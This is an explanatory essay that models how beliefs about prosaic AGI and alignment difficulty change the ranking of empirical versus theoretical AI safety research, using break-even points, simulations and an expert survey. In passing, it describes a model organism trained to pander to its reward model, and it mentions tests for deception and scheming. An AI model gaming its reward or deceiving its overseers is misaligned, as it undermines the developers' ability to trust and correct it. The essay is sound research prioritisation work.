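# How rankings of AI safety research agendas change with beliefs about the route to AGI and the difficulty of alignment

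## What is being ranked, and which beliefs the ranking depends on

AI safety research is the technical study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend and how to keep their failures from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns systems that do not exist yet, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. Researchers group their projects into many agendas. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third edition of an annual survey of the field, contains about 800 links. Funders cannot pay for all of this work, and each researcher can do only a little of it, so both rank agendas, some with explicit scores and others with a rough estimate of expected benefit.

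A recurring choice in these rankings is whether the next researcher, or the next million dollars, should go to experiments on current AI models or to theory.

### An experiment and a theorem

Empirical work is safety research that uses experiments on existing AI models. It includes evaluations, oversight, training methods and applied interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings for a practical purpose). Foundational work is research towards a general theory of agents, reasoning, decision-making or learning that could lead to safe designs. Its best-known form is agent foundations, which the *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt* (2025) describes as the theory of how intelligent agents should make decisions.

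*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) describes an example of empirical work at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger leads a team there that works on alignment, the task of making a system's aims match its developers' intentions. The researchers prepared synthetic documents about a kind of AI that panders to its reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. They fine-tuned a language model on these documents, then trained it to show some of the habits the documents described. The model picked up the remaining habits without being trained on them. Researchers call a deliberately flawed model like this a model organism. Because they know its flaw, they can test whether a method finds or removes it.

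Logical induction is an example of foundational work. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) lists it among the products of the agenda championed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Standard models of rational agents assume a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real computer does. A machine that has not yet calculated some distant digit of pi should still be able to give sensible odds on it, and to improve those odds as it computes more. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed a definition of "sensible". They treated the odds as prices in a market and required that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. They then proved that an algorithm can meet this condition, although theirs is far too slow for practical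 use.

The experiment shows how current language models respond to a certain kind of training. The theorem applies to reasoners of any design, but using it to make a product safer would take many steps that are open to dispute.

### Three beliefs to keep apart

Which of these projects deserves the money depends on three beliefs that are easy to confuse: how likely AGI is to come from today's methods, how hard it is to align, and whether aligning it requires theory.

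Prosaic AGI is AGI that developers build by extending today's machine-learning methods, without a new theory of intelligence. The term goes back to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2016, before the first GPT model, claimed only a reasonable chance, above 10%, that AGI would arrive this way. Beliefs about prosaic AGI matter because experiments on current models might teach us little about a system of a different design. *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*, the write-up of a 2018 session that the researcher Jan Leike helped to run, discusses a comparison with people who studied road safety in the age of the horse carriage. Their work on horse waste would have been no use for cars, but they could also have invented brakes, stop lights and seat belts, all of which cars need. A low credence (degree of belief, stated as a probability) in prosaic AGI therefore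 makes empirical work less valuable but not worthless, and how much value remains depends on the project. The session's two hosts thought that work on designing good objectives for AI systems did not depend on details such as gradient-based learning, so it would lose little value if the architecture changed.

Alignability is how much research, and of what kind, it takes to make an AGI reliably do what its developers intend. It is separate from the route to AGI. Christiano takes prosaic AGI seriously, yet in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* he put the risk from alignment failure at roughly 10%. That estimate counts only cases where people try to build an AI that does what they want and get one that isn't trying to. Researchers at MIRI have granted that prosaic AGI might arrive and concluded that humanity would then be in deep trouble. Someone who expects a wholly new paradigm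 could consistently think that its systems will be easy to align by trial and error.

Whether foundational work is necessary is a separate question from how hard alignment is, because a problem can be very hard without theory being the missing piece. Hubinger thinks alignment may well be as hard as the Apollo programme, yet he recommends interpretability, model organisms, better oversight and similar projects, and doesn't call for a general theory of agency. People can also support theoretical work without thinking it necessary. Rice and Manheim distinguish four arguments for MIRI's agenda, and the most modest is that such research has some incidental use, such as helping researchers understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures.

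Under the other three arguments, the theory is necessary, but what it must provide differs. On the "deconfusion" argument, researchers need clearer concepts of agency and reasoning before they can align anything, much as nobody could have planned a Moon landing without calculus and Newtonian physics. The "precise specification" argument requires a theory exact enough to build at least one safe agent from the ground up. The "prediction" argument requires a theory that would let researchers predict the behaviour of any agent, including one that consists of an opaque neural network. This difference affects the ranking because, if AGI is prosaic, a recipe for building some other kind of agent is of little use unless developers switch to it. A theory that covers all agents is much more ambitious, but it would apply to the neural network developers actually have.

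Christiano pointed out early on that anyone who claims alignment is infeasible without theory must show that every other approach fails, which is very hard to do. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) adds that safety in fields such as aviation and nuclear power came mostly from many layers of precautions, and that cryptography is one of the few exceptions. But it concedes that steam engines did not become safe without most of thermodynamics, nor aircraft without an understanding of fluid flow. The comparison with engineering therefore does not settle the matter in favour of experiments, though it does suggest that where theory was necessary, it was often theory about the particular machine, developed alongside work on the machine.

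### Four cases of alignability

Most discussions of difficulty use a five-point scale from Chris Olah of Anthropic: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. (P versus NP is the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.) Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) has a coarser division into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, and *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* has a finer one. Four cases are enough for choosing between experiments and theory, and they match the other two scales approximately.

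| Case | What holds in it | Anthropic's scenario | Mark on Olah's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engineering suffices | Existing techniques and normal care are largely enough | Optimistic | Trivial to steam engine |
| Iterated experiments suffice | A large effort of testing and correction succeeds without a general theory | Intermediate | Steam engine to Apollo |
| Theory is necessary | Experiments alone fail, and a conceptual advance is missing | None of its own | P versus NP |
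| No research succeeds in time | Alignment is impossible, or the solution comes too late | Pessimistic | Impossible, or any harder mark with too little time |

These cases differ in the kind of work they require as well as the amount. *How hard a problem is alignment* gives rough estimates, made with the help of language models, of the labour behind each of Olah's comparisons. Steam-engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries. Apollo and the rocketry that led up to it took more than three million. P versus NP has so far taken only 3,000 to 6,000, and money would not speed it up much, since few people are able to work on it. According to the essay, someone who places alignment in that class has to believe that much current safety work will not carry over to superintelligent systems, and that success requires some abstract advance which at most a few researchers are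 pursuing.

The value of an added researcher varies widely with the difficulty of alignment. Where ordinary engineering suffices, there is little catastrophic risk from misalignment left for empirical or foundational work to reduce. Empirical work is most valuable where iterated experiments suffice, and foundational work where theory is necessary. Where neither can solve the problem in time, research can still have value as evidence. Anthropic says that in a pessimistic scenario its role would be to show that safety techniques cannot prevent disaster, so that the world's institutions can act to stop the development of dangerous AI. The time available matters particularly for theory. *Saturating the difficulty levels of alignment*, a short essay in favour of spreading work across levels of difficulty, grants that agendas for the hardest version of the problem will probably take too long to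 have much effect.

Alignability is separate from how likely things are to turn out well. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a reply to Hubinger, argues that humanity could fail even at that modest level of difficulty if governments and developers do not take the risk of extinction more seriously. A reader who knows only that someone expects catastrophe cannot tell which of the four cases that person has in mind, or which research they would fund.

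### From beliefs to the value of a grant

To turn such beliefs into a ranking, funders commonly use three quantities: importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much risk a solved problem would remove, tractability how much progress added resources buy, and neglectedness how few resources the problem has now. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, first created the framework. The version in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that gives career advice, defines the quantities (under slightly different names) so that they multiply:

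- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar, or per extra researcher if resources are counted in people. "Share of the problem solved" cancels between importance and tractability, and "percentage increase in resources" cancels between tractability and neglectedness.

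An example with invented numbers shows how the multiplication works. For simplicity, it counts a 5% increase in spending as one twentieth of a doubling.

| Illustrative input | Experiments | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed by solving the whole problem | 2 percentage points | 4 percentage points |
| Share of the problem that a doubling of resources solves | 10% | 1% |
| Current annual spending | $20 million | $4 million |
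| Increase from an extra $1 million | 5% | 25% |
| Risk removed by the extra $1 million | 0.01 percentage points | 0.01 percentage points |

The two agendas tie here. Theory is one-tenth as tractable as the other agenda, but it would remove twice as much risk, and the same grant would enlarge its field five times as much.

80,000 Hours warns that a narrow problem tends to score better than a broad one, as malaria does against global health. A hand-picked line of model evaluations would have the same unfair advantage over "foundational work" as a whole. Indirect effort also complicates the scoring, because AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products reliable, and some of what they do for that purpose is empirical safety work, even if it isn't labelled that way. 80,000 Hours advises counting only direct effort under neglectedness, then lowering tractability to account for indirect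 effort, since additional work achieves less where others have already tried the promising ideas.

The three contested beliefs affect the ranking through expected value, the average of a project's value over the possible states of the world, weighted by their probabilities. A 10% chance of solving a whole problem therefore counts the same as certainly solving a tenth of it. Suppose, again for illustration, that the theory grant removes 0.04 percentage points of risk if theory is necessary and nothing otherwise, while the experimental grant removes 0.02 points if iterated experiments suffice and nothing otherwise. If we give 25% credence to theory being necessary and 50% to experiments sufficing, each grant has an expected value of 0.01 points, as in the table. If ten percentage points of credence then move from experiments to theory, the theory grant's expected value rises to 0.014 points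 and the experimental grant's falls to 0.008. If, in addition, results on today's models carried over only to prosaic AGI, an 80% credence in prosaic AGI would cut the experimental grant's expected value by another fifth.

### When an order is more reliable than its scores

A sensitivity analysis recalculates a result with other plausible inputs to see which changes alter the conclusion. For a ranking, the conclusion is the order of the agendas, which can stay the same even if the scores are badly wrong. If the total risk from AI is ten times smaller than a funder assumed, and the mistake inflated every agenda's importance by the same factor, all the scores fall tenfold and the order doesn't change. This is one reason to trust such scores more for comparison than as absolute estimates, and 80,000 Hours also prefers to use them this way.

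Credences about alignability do not cancel in this way. The four cases are mutually exclusive, so raising the credence in one lowers the total credence in the others, and one agenda's score can rise by exactly as much as its rival's falls. When two agendas are nearly tied, a small shift is enough to reverse their order. The value of an input at which the order reverses is its break-even point. A large gap between the scores makes a reversal somewhat less likely. 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in an order when the scores differ by a factor of a hundred, and regards a factor of about thirty or less as closer to a tie. By that standard, many comparisons between two serious safety agendas are probably close.

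Few published models compare agendas on these beliefs. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, noted that earlier overviews did not rank research directions, and presented their ranking as the first to cover a comprehensive set of topics. Their experts rated statements about importance and tractability that did not specify a route to AGI or how difficult alignment is, so a low rating for theory could reflect any of the three beliefs. In a series of essays on "pragmatic" AI safety, Dan Hendrycks and a co-author rated problems on importance, neglectedness and tractability, but they included only problems that suit empirical machine-learning research, which excludes foundational work. The available cases therefore range from expert surveys to a single funder's estimate for one agenda, and in many of them the reader has to infer the credences from the reasons people gave.

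## A two-agenda model and its break-even points

A funder who wants to know how far a belief must change before it reverses a ranking needs a formula that includes that belief. The model below compares adding one researcher to empirical work with adding one to foundational work. It has seven inputs, and all its numbers are illustrative, not taken from a survey or a headcount.

### The worlds in which an added researcher matters

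Two of the four cases of alignability drop out at the start, because an added researcher changes nothing where ordinary engineering suffices or where no research succeeds in time. Every credence in the model is therefore conditional on being in one of the remaining worlds:

- p is the credence that AGI is prosaic.
- h is the credence that aligning it requires theory, given that it is prosaic.
- u is the credence that today's foundational work carries over, given that AGI comes from some other paradigm.

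Experiments on today's models decide the outcome if AGI is prosaic and theory is unnecessary, which has probability e = p(1 − h). Foundational work decides the outcome if AGI is prosaic and theory is necessary, or if AGI has another design and today's theory still applies to it. The total probability of these two cases is f = ph + (1 − p)u. Neither agenda helps if AGI has another design and today's theory doesn't apply to it, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − u).

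An agenda "decides the outcome" if its success would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. Assuming that exactly one agenda decides the outcome in each world is a strong simplification. So is assuming that experiments on current models become worthless after a paradigm change, since some of their results could still hold.

### What one more researcher adds

The probabilities e and f measure how often each agenda matters. The model must also include the chance that one more researcher turns failure into success. The usual assumption is that research has logarithmic returns, so each doubling of resources adds the same amount to the chance of success.

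The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* derives this assumption from ignorance. Suppose that a problem yields completely once researchers have put in a certain amount of effort, D, and not at all before. Nobody knows D even to an order of magnitude. As a rough test of such ignorance, the essay proposes that no tenfold range of D should hold more than 30% of the probability. On a logarithmic scale, beliefs about D then form a broad, smooth hump, and a flat line is a tolerable approximation to the middle of it. If x is the least effort that could plausibly suffice and y is the most, the chance of success by the time effort reaches z is

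log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x).

If x is 10 person-years and y is 10,000, every doubling of effort adds about 10 percentage points. The next person-year adds 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x)), which is 0.29 percentage points after 50 person-years and 0.014 points after 1,000. The flat line is never exactly right. However, a power-law distribution for D, another common starting point, also makes the value of the next unit of effort proportional to 1/z. If the problem may be impossible, the Global Priorities Project advises multiplying the value of working on it by the probability that it is possible. The factors e and f make a similar adjustment here.

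An agenda contains many problems, so the argument has to extend from single problems to fields. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas with many dissimilar problems. He cites Nicholas Rescher's observation that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. Approvals of new drugs in the United States have followed a similar pattern, although it is unclear how much of that is because researchers had used up the easy discoveries. Logarithmic returns fit these few series loosely, but well enough to be a reasonable default assumption.

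Let t stand for an agenda's tractability per doubling of its researchers, and n for the number of researchers it has now. One more person enlarges the field by 1/n, so the value of that person is proportional to e·tE/nE in empirical work and f·tF/nF in foundational work. Foundational work leads when

f/e > (tE/tF) × (nF/nE).

The terms on the left are beliefs about AGI and alignment, while those on the right describe the two research fields. A person could therefore agree with MIRI about the nature of the problem and still prefer to fund experiments, because theory progresses so slowly.

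In the derivation, z is all the effort spent so far, but the model substitutes current headcount, n. This is harmless if the two fields have grown at similar rates. An older field that has grown slowly has more past work behind each current researcher, so its headcount makes it look more neglected than it is. Logarithmic returns also fit some kinds of work better than others. The Global Priorities Project contrasts problems of unknown difficulty with engineering problems that consist of repeating a known task, and running an established evaluation on each new model is closer to the second kind. Returns to such work may be nearly proportional to effort, so dividing by nE may undervalue it.

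### Where the order flips

Someone fairly confident in today's methods might set p = 0.9, h = 0.1 and u = 0.5, which gives e = 0.81, f = 0.14 and f/e of about 0.17. If empirical work is ten times as tractable as foundational work, and there are 1,000 empirical researchers and 50 foundational ones, the right-hand side of the rule is 10 × 50/1,000, or 0.5. Since 0.17 is about a third of 0.5, the next researcher is worth nearly three times as much in empirical work as in foundational work.

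Because theory is a tenth as tractable as empirical work, its field would have to double ten times, from 50 researchers to about 51,000, to match the progress that empirical work makes with one doubling. Theory stays within a factor of three of empirical work only because its field is so small.

Each break-even point is the value of one input that makes the two sides of the rule equal when the other inputs keep their starting values. For h, the equation is (0.9h + 0.05) ÷ (0.9(1 − h)) = 0.5, which gives h ≈ 0.30.

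| Input (all values illustrative) | Starting value | Foundational work leads if the input is |
|---|---|---|
| h, credence that prosaic AGI requires theory | 0.1 | above about 0.30 |
| p, credence in prosaic AGI | 0.9 | below about 0.59 |
| tE/tF, relative tractability of empirical work | 10 | below about 3.5 |
| nF, foundational researchers | 50 | below about 17 |
| nE, empirical researchers | 1,000 | above about 2,900 |
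| u, credence that theory carries over to another paradigm | 0.5 | no value is enough |

The high credence in prosaic AGI explains the last row. Worlds with another paradigm have only a tenth of the probability, so f/e would be at most 0.23 even if theory were certain to carry over.

The break-even point for p is the least solid, because it depends on the assumption that experiments lose all their value outside prosaic AGI. If they keep half of it, e rises to p(1 − h) + 0.5(1 − p), and the break-even point falls from 0.59 to about 0.42. Someone who thinks a new paradigm is slightly more likely than not would then favour experiments.

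Health economists call this procedure threshold analysis. *A Computationally Efficient Method for Probabilistic Parameter Threshold Analysis* defines a threshold as a point where two options have equal net benefit and no other option has more. With only two agendas, the second condition always holds. If a funder adds a third, such as work on AI policy, experiments and theory might tie at a point where the third agenda is better than both.

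### Pessimism and the need for theory

Funders who disagree about the chance of catastrophe can still agree about the two agendas, because the model leaves out the worlds in which research makes no difference. Suppose one funder gives 50% credence to alignment being easy enough for ordinary engineering and 20% to its being hopeless, while another gives 20% to easy and 50% to hopeless. Their forecasts of catastrophe will be far apart, but both leave 30% for the worlds in which research matters. If they also agree on the other inputs, they should assign the two agendas the same values and so rank them in the same order.

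If a funder puts 98% probability on alignment being hopeless and 1% on it being easy, only 1% is left for the worlds where technical research can change the outcome. Both agendas are then worth a thirtieth of their earlier value, and money may do more good outside technical research. Their ranking doesn't change, because the same factor multiplies both values.

Moving 30 points from easy to hopeless had no effect on the order, but a far smaller shift among the middle cases reverses it. With the starting inputs and 30% for the worlds in which research matters, the first funder has 24.3 percentage points of credence on worlds that experiments decide and 4.2 on worlds that theory decides. The two agendas tie when theory has half as many points as experiments. Moving 5.3 points from "experiments suffice" to "theory is necessary" produces that tie, with 19.0 points for experiments and 9.5 for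 theory, and moving more puts theory ahead.

This result holds only while the other inputs stay fixed, but evidence that makes someone more pessimistic tends to change several beliefs at once. If every known training method failed to remove deceptive behaviour from a model, a reasonable person might give more credence both to hopelessness and to the need for theory, and only the second change would favour foundational work. If the pessimism came from a belief that AGI is near, it might count against foundational work by lowering tF, because theory would have less time to mature. So pessimists may well fund either more or less foundational work than optimists do.

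### Multiplying before averaging

Short timelines to AGI may change both how often theory is decisive and how much a theorist can achieve. If these inputs change together, filling in the formula with their average values can give the wrong result. They have to be multiplied within each scenario before the results are averaged.

Consider two illustrative scenarios for foundational work.

| | Short timelines | Long timelines |
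|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| f, probability that theory decides the outcome | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| tF, tractability of theory | 0.2 | 2 |
| f × tF | 0.01 | 0.8 |

The correct average is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.247. Someone who averages the inputs first gets 0.155 for f and 0.74 for tF, whose product is 0.115. This shortcut understates the value by more than half because it ignores that theory is most tractable in the scenario where it is most often needed. The difference, 0.132, is the covariance of f and tF, a measure of how much they rise and fall together.

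The shortcut can also give a figure that is too high. If the two values of f were swapped and everything else stayed the same, theory would be decisive mainly under short timelines. The correct figure would then be 0.086, but the shortcut would give 0.218. The direction of the error depends on how the inputs are related, so a funder cannot apply a standard correction.

Keeping the scenarios apart also shows that, in the first version, 97% of the value of foundational work comes from the long-timeline scenario, to which the funder gives only 30% credence. A funder who learned that timelines were certainly short would have to cut their estimate of this value from 0.247 to 0.01, even though their credence in short timelines had risen only from 70% to 100%. To compare the two agendas, the funder also needs separate values of e and tE for experiments in each scenario.

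### Moving several inputs at once

The break-even table varies one input at a time. This is the most common form of sensitivity analysis, but it can make a ranking look more robust than it is. In *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) reviewed 131 papers on real options, a way of valuing the freedom to delay or change an investment. They found that the field relies heavily on one-at-a-time tests. They object that such tests miss every joint effect, even in a formula as simple as quantity times price. The same objection applies to the rule for the two agendas, which consists mostly of products and ratios.

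Experiments still rank first if p falls from 0.9 to 0.75 or if h rises from 0.1 to 0.25, but theory ranks first if both change. Similarly, on the other side of the rule, neither a tractability ratio of 6 nor a count of 28 theorists would change the ranking alone, but together they just barely would. None of these errors would be surprising in estimates of this kind.

Varying two inputs over a grid makes such combinations visible. The entries below are values of f/e, with u still at 0.5.

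| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| h = 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

If empirical work is ten times as tractable, theory needs more than 0.5 and leads in two of the four cells. At five times, it needs more than 0.25 and leads in three. At twenty times, it needs more than 1 and leads in none. Theory therefore leads in five of the twelve combinations. Experiments have a threefold lead at the starting values, but a funder who regarded the twelve combinations as equally likely would see only a 7 in 12 chance that experiments were ahead.

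Monte Carlo simulation extends this to all the inputs together. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, draws one value from each, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to see how often theory leads. Kozlova and Yeomans count this as a full sensitivity analysis only if the analyst also traces the spread of results back to the inputs. For a result that can only be one order or the other, they describe Monte Carlo filtering, which sorts the runs into two groups by outcome and then checks which inputs differ between the groups. In the twelve combinations above, h is 0.3 in four of the five cases where theory leads and in only two of the other seven. The values of p are split much more evenly. Within those ranges, then, the order depends more on h than on p.

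Few analysts go this far. According to *sensobol* (2021), a paper on software for such analyses, one reason may be their "destructive honesty": the uncertainty they uncover can be too wide for the model to guide policy. The same could happen with agenda rankings, but a funder who learns that either order is almost equally likely has still learned how much confidence to place in the ranking.

### Distributions in place of point estimates: "Dissolving AI Risk"

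The best-known use of simulation in this area, *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022), estimates the size of the risk. It starts from a model by Joseph Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires a sequence of six conditions, including that aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI and that a misaligned system gains enough power to disempower humanity. Bates asked members of online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each condition, given the ones before it, and 42 people answered. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI.

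Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each multiplying together six answers, one drawn at random from the respondents for each step. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The distribution is lopsided because one very low answer makes the whole product low, and the other answers, which can be at most 100%, cannot raise it.

The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is harder to defend as a guide to spending because it is a geometric mean, which gives low results much more weight than an ordinary average does. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one with a 2% risk and the other with a 50% risk. A grant that removes a tenth of whatever risk exists would lower the expected risk by a tenth of 26%, the ordinary average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a risk of only 12.5%, so a funder who used it would undervalue the grant by about half.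 Bates puts the ordinary average of the simulated worlds at perhaps 15%, not far below the original 18.7%. The two should be close, because the average of the products of independent draws in principle equals the product of their averages.

The method's weak point is its assumption that the inputs are independent. Bates calls it "incredibly brittle" to correlated inputs and gives an example that bears directly on the two agendas: if AGI arrived through the emulation of human brains, it might also be easy to align, because it would already have human values. The simulation draws each answer separately, so it cannot represent such a link between the route to AGI and the ease of alignment. The timelines example went wrong for the same reason. The essay won a third prize in a 2023 Open Philanthropy contest, but Jason Schukraft writes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI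 Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

The simulation's method is more useful for ranking agendas than its result, because a lower total risk does not by itself change their order. To inform the ranking, a simulation would have to sample p, h, u, the tractabilities and the headcounts, with their correlations, and count how often theory ranked first.

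### What it would be worth to know an input

An input can be very uncertain and still not be worth investigating. Value-of-information analysis measures how much better a decision would be if the funder knew the input before choosing. This is the value of the best choice under each possible answer, averaged over the answers, minus the value of the best choice without the information.

At the starting values, one more researcher is worth 81 units in empirical work and 28 in foundational work, on an arbitrary scale (with tF set to 1 and results multiplied by 10,000). Suppose the 10% credence in h comes from an 80% chance that prosaic AGI never requires theory and a 20% chance that it requires theory half the time.

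| Illustrative case | Empirical work | Foundational work | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0 (80% likely) | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| h = 0.5 (20% likely) | 45 | 100 | 100 |
| Average, without knowing which | 81 | 28 | 81 |

A funder who must choose now picks experiments and gets 81. A funder who could learn h first would get 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 100 = 92. Knowing h is worth 11 units per researcher, or about 14%, even though experiments are far ahead at the average value of h. Knowing u is worth nothing here, because foundational work would reach only 38 even if u were 1, so no value of u would change the decision.

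*Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* (Glynn, Griffin and colleagues, 2024) lists what makes information about an input valuable: how uncertain the input is, how strongly it affects the result, and how close the decision already is. It also warns against adding up the values of learning about each input separately. In its example, a model of breast cancer treatment, one treatment was already 99.5% likely to be the more cost-effective. Learning the effect of treatment intensity would have been worth 0.36 quality-adjusted life-years a year across all UK patients, and learning the effect of the new technique 0.19. Learning both would have been worth 2.41, because only unfavourable answers to both questions were likely to change the choice.

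The credence u could behave in the same way. Changing u alone from the starting values cannot reverse the order, and neither can lowering p alone to 0.7. But if p is 0.7 and u is 0.9, f/e rises to 0.54 and theory leads. A funder who dismissed u after varying each parameter separately would miss this.

These calculations give an upper limit, since real studies of h would be slow and inconclusive. They also leave out the resources needed to get the information. For example, a funder who spends a year investigating whether theory is necessary leaves less time to develop it.

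### Harm, interaction and critical mass

The formula leaves out any harm that research might do. Some safety work also makes AI systems more capable or more profitable, and may bring AGI closer. With the starting inputs, and assuming theory did no harm, experiments would lose their lead if this harm cancelled about two-thirds of the benefit of an added experimenter. Allowing for harm also undoes part of the earlier result about pessimism. The credence in worlds where alignment is hopeless no longer cancels out, because faster progress brings the disaster forward in those worlds. Evidence that persuades governments to halt development would have the opposite effect, and most of its value would also be in worlds that the model leaves out.

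The agendas may also depend on each other. Researchers would use a theory of how goals form in neural networks to choose experiments, and use the results to decide which parts of the theory to discard. If both agendas must succeed, the value of progress on one is proportional to the other's chance of success. If experiments had a 50% chance of succeeding and theory a 5% chance, this alone would make an additional theorist ten times as valuable as an additional experimenter. A model that divides worlds into those where success depends on experiments and those where it depends on theory omits such cases, and so probably undervalues whichever agenda is further behind.

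Theory's main advantage in the model is that few people work on it, since logarithmic returns make the first few researchers the most valuable. But a very small field may lack supervisors for newcomers and reviewers who can spot a mistake in a proof, so an added researcher might achieve little until others joined. Cotton-Barratt agrees that the logarithmic law fails at the very start of a field, though he expects early returns to be higher than the law predicts. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler in which the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields and with the square root of that total in young ones. Under square-root returns, quadrupling the number of researchers halves the value of adding another, whereas logarithmic returns cut it to a quarter. Diminishing returns would then reduce the value of a large grant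 to theory less than the logarithmic formula implies.

The study counted contributors, which may be a poor measure of progress, and it doesn't show whether a field of a dozen people can function. The break-even point for nF is therefore the least reliable when taken at face value. By the formula, theory would become the better investment if its field shrank from 50 researchers to fewer than 17. But if the researchers who left had been training the rest, their departure could lower tF enough to outweigh the increased value of the next recruit in a smaller field.

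## Expert scorecards of importance and tractability

Funders rarely have estimates for all seven inputs of such a model. It is much easier to ask specialists to rate each research area on a short scale, and then to rank the areas by their combined ratings. But the ratings depend on beliefs about AGI and alignment that the raters usually don't state, and the wording of the questions affects which areas can score well.

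### A survey of 105 research areas

For their 2025 survey, O'Brien and colleagues divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers, starting with first authors on representative papers, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent picked one or more of 20 broad categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas in them. This produced 546 assessments, about five per area.

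Respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The statement on importance was that resolving an area's core challenges and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage). The statement on tractability was that about $10 million of additional, targeted investment over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. O'Brien's team multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They excluded 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question, which left 76 in the final table.

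| Rank | Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, persuasion, scheming and situational awareness | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
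| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 53 | Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 (10) | 3.20 (10) | 11.84 |
| 59 | Embedded agency | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 10.96 |

Researchers in the top area try to forecast which new abilities models will gain as developers make them larger. Three of the next four areas involve testing models for dangerous abilities, and the other involves developing tools to track what AI agents do. Decision theory and embedded agency both belong to agent foundations. Decision theory studies formal rules for making rational and safe choices. Embedded agency studies how an agent with limited computing power can reason about a world it is part of, when no clear boundary separates it from its surroundings.

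O'Brien and colleagues conclude that experts preferred practical evaluation to theoretical frameworks, and that theory clustered at the bottom of the table. But the last three places all went to topics in the theory of deep learning, which includes questions such as why networks with far more parameters than they seem to need still work well on new data. Agent foundations ranked in the lower middle. Some research aimed mainly at understanding did well. Work on the mechanisms and limits of reasoning in language models ranked 12th, and all three people who rated it gave it the maximum score for importance.

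The low scores for agent foundations came from respondents who had chosen "theoretical foundations and provable safety" as an area of expertise, since only they rated decision theory and embedded agency. If they were biased towards their own field, the scores are too high. But the category also includes formal verification and control theory, so some of the raters may never have worked on theories of agency.

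A more serious problem is that different small groups rated embedded agency and cyber evaluations, so nobody had to compare the two. A group that was stricter about giving 5s would have lowered its own areas in the ranking. Comparisons within a category are safer because mostly the same people rated its areas. Within the theory category, verifiable AI architectures came first (45th overall), followed by decision theory, formal verification, embedded agency, causal models of incentives and control theory (72nd).

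### How far a rating moves an area

O'Brien and colleagues did not test how their ranking would change with different ratings. The re-rankings below are simple arithmetic on their published averages, not results of the survey.

The top area's rank is sensitive to a single rating. All three importance raters gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, its average would have been 4.33 and its score 18.4, which would have put it 6th. If one had given it a 1, it would have ranked 23rd. Only eight of the 76 areas had as few as three importance ratings, and they include the top two and the bottom three. Small groups of raters produce extreme averages more often than large ones, so some of these positions are probably partly due to chance.

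The low rank of agent foundations is better supported, because 10 or 11 people rated it. If one person had changed both ratings of embedded agency from 1 to 5, the area would have risen only to 43rd. A larger rise would require other raters to change their scores too.

| Change to the average rating | Decision theory (now 53rd) | Embedded agency (now 59th) |
|---|---|---|
| Importance one point higher | 28th | 37th |
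| Tractability one point higher | 24th | 32nd |
| Importance raised to 5 | about 19th | about 25th |
| Tractability raised to 5 | 7th | 11th |

Someone certain that AGI cannot be aligned without a theory of embedded agency would rate the importance of embedded agency at 5. It would still reach only about 25th place, because the higher rating multiplies its score by 1.4. In the two-agenda model, the same change of belief could make foundational work several times as valuable. The survey's scale allows little difference in score between an area that might be useful and one that is essential.

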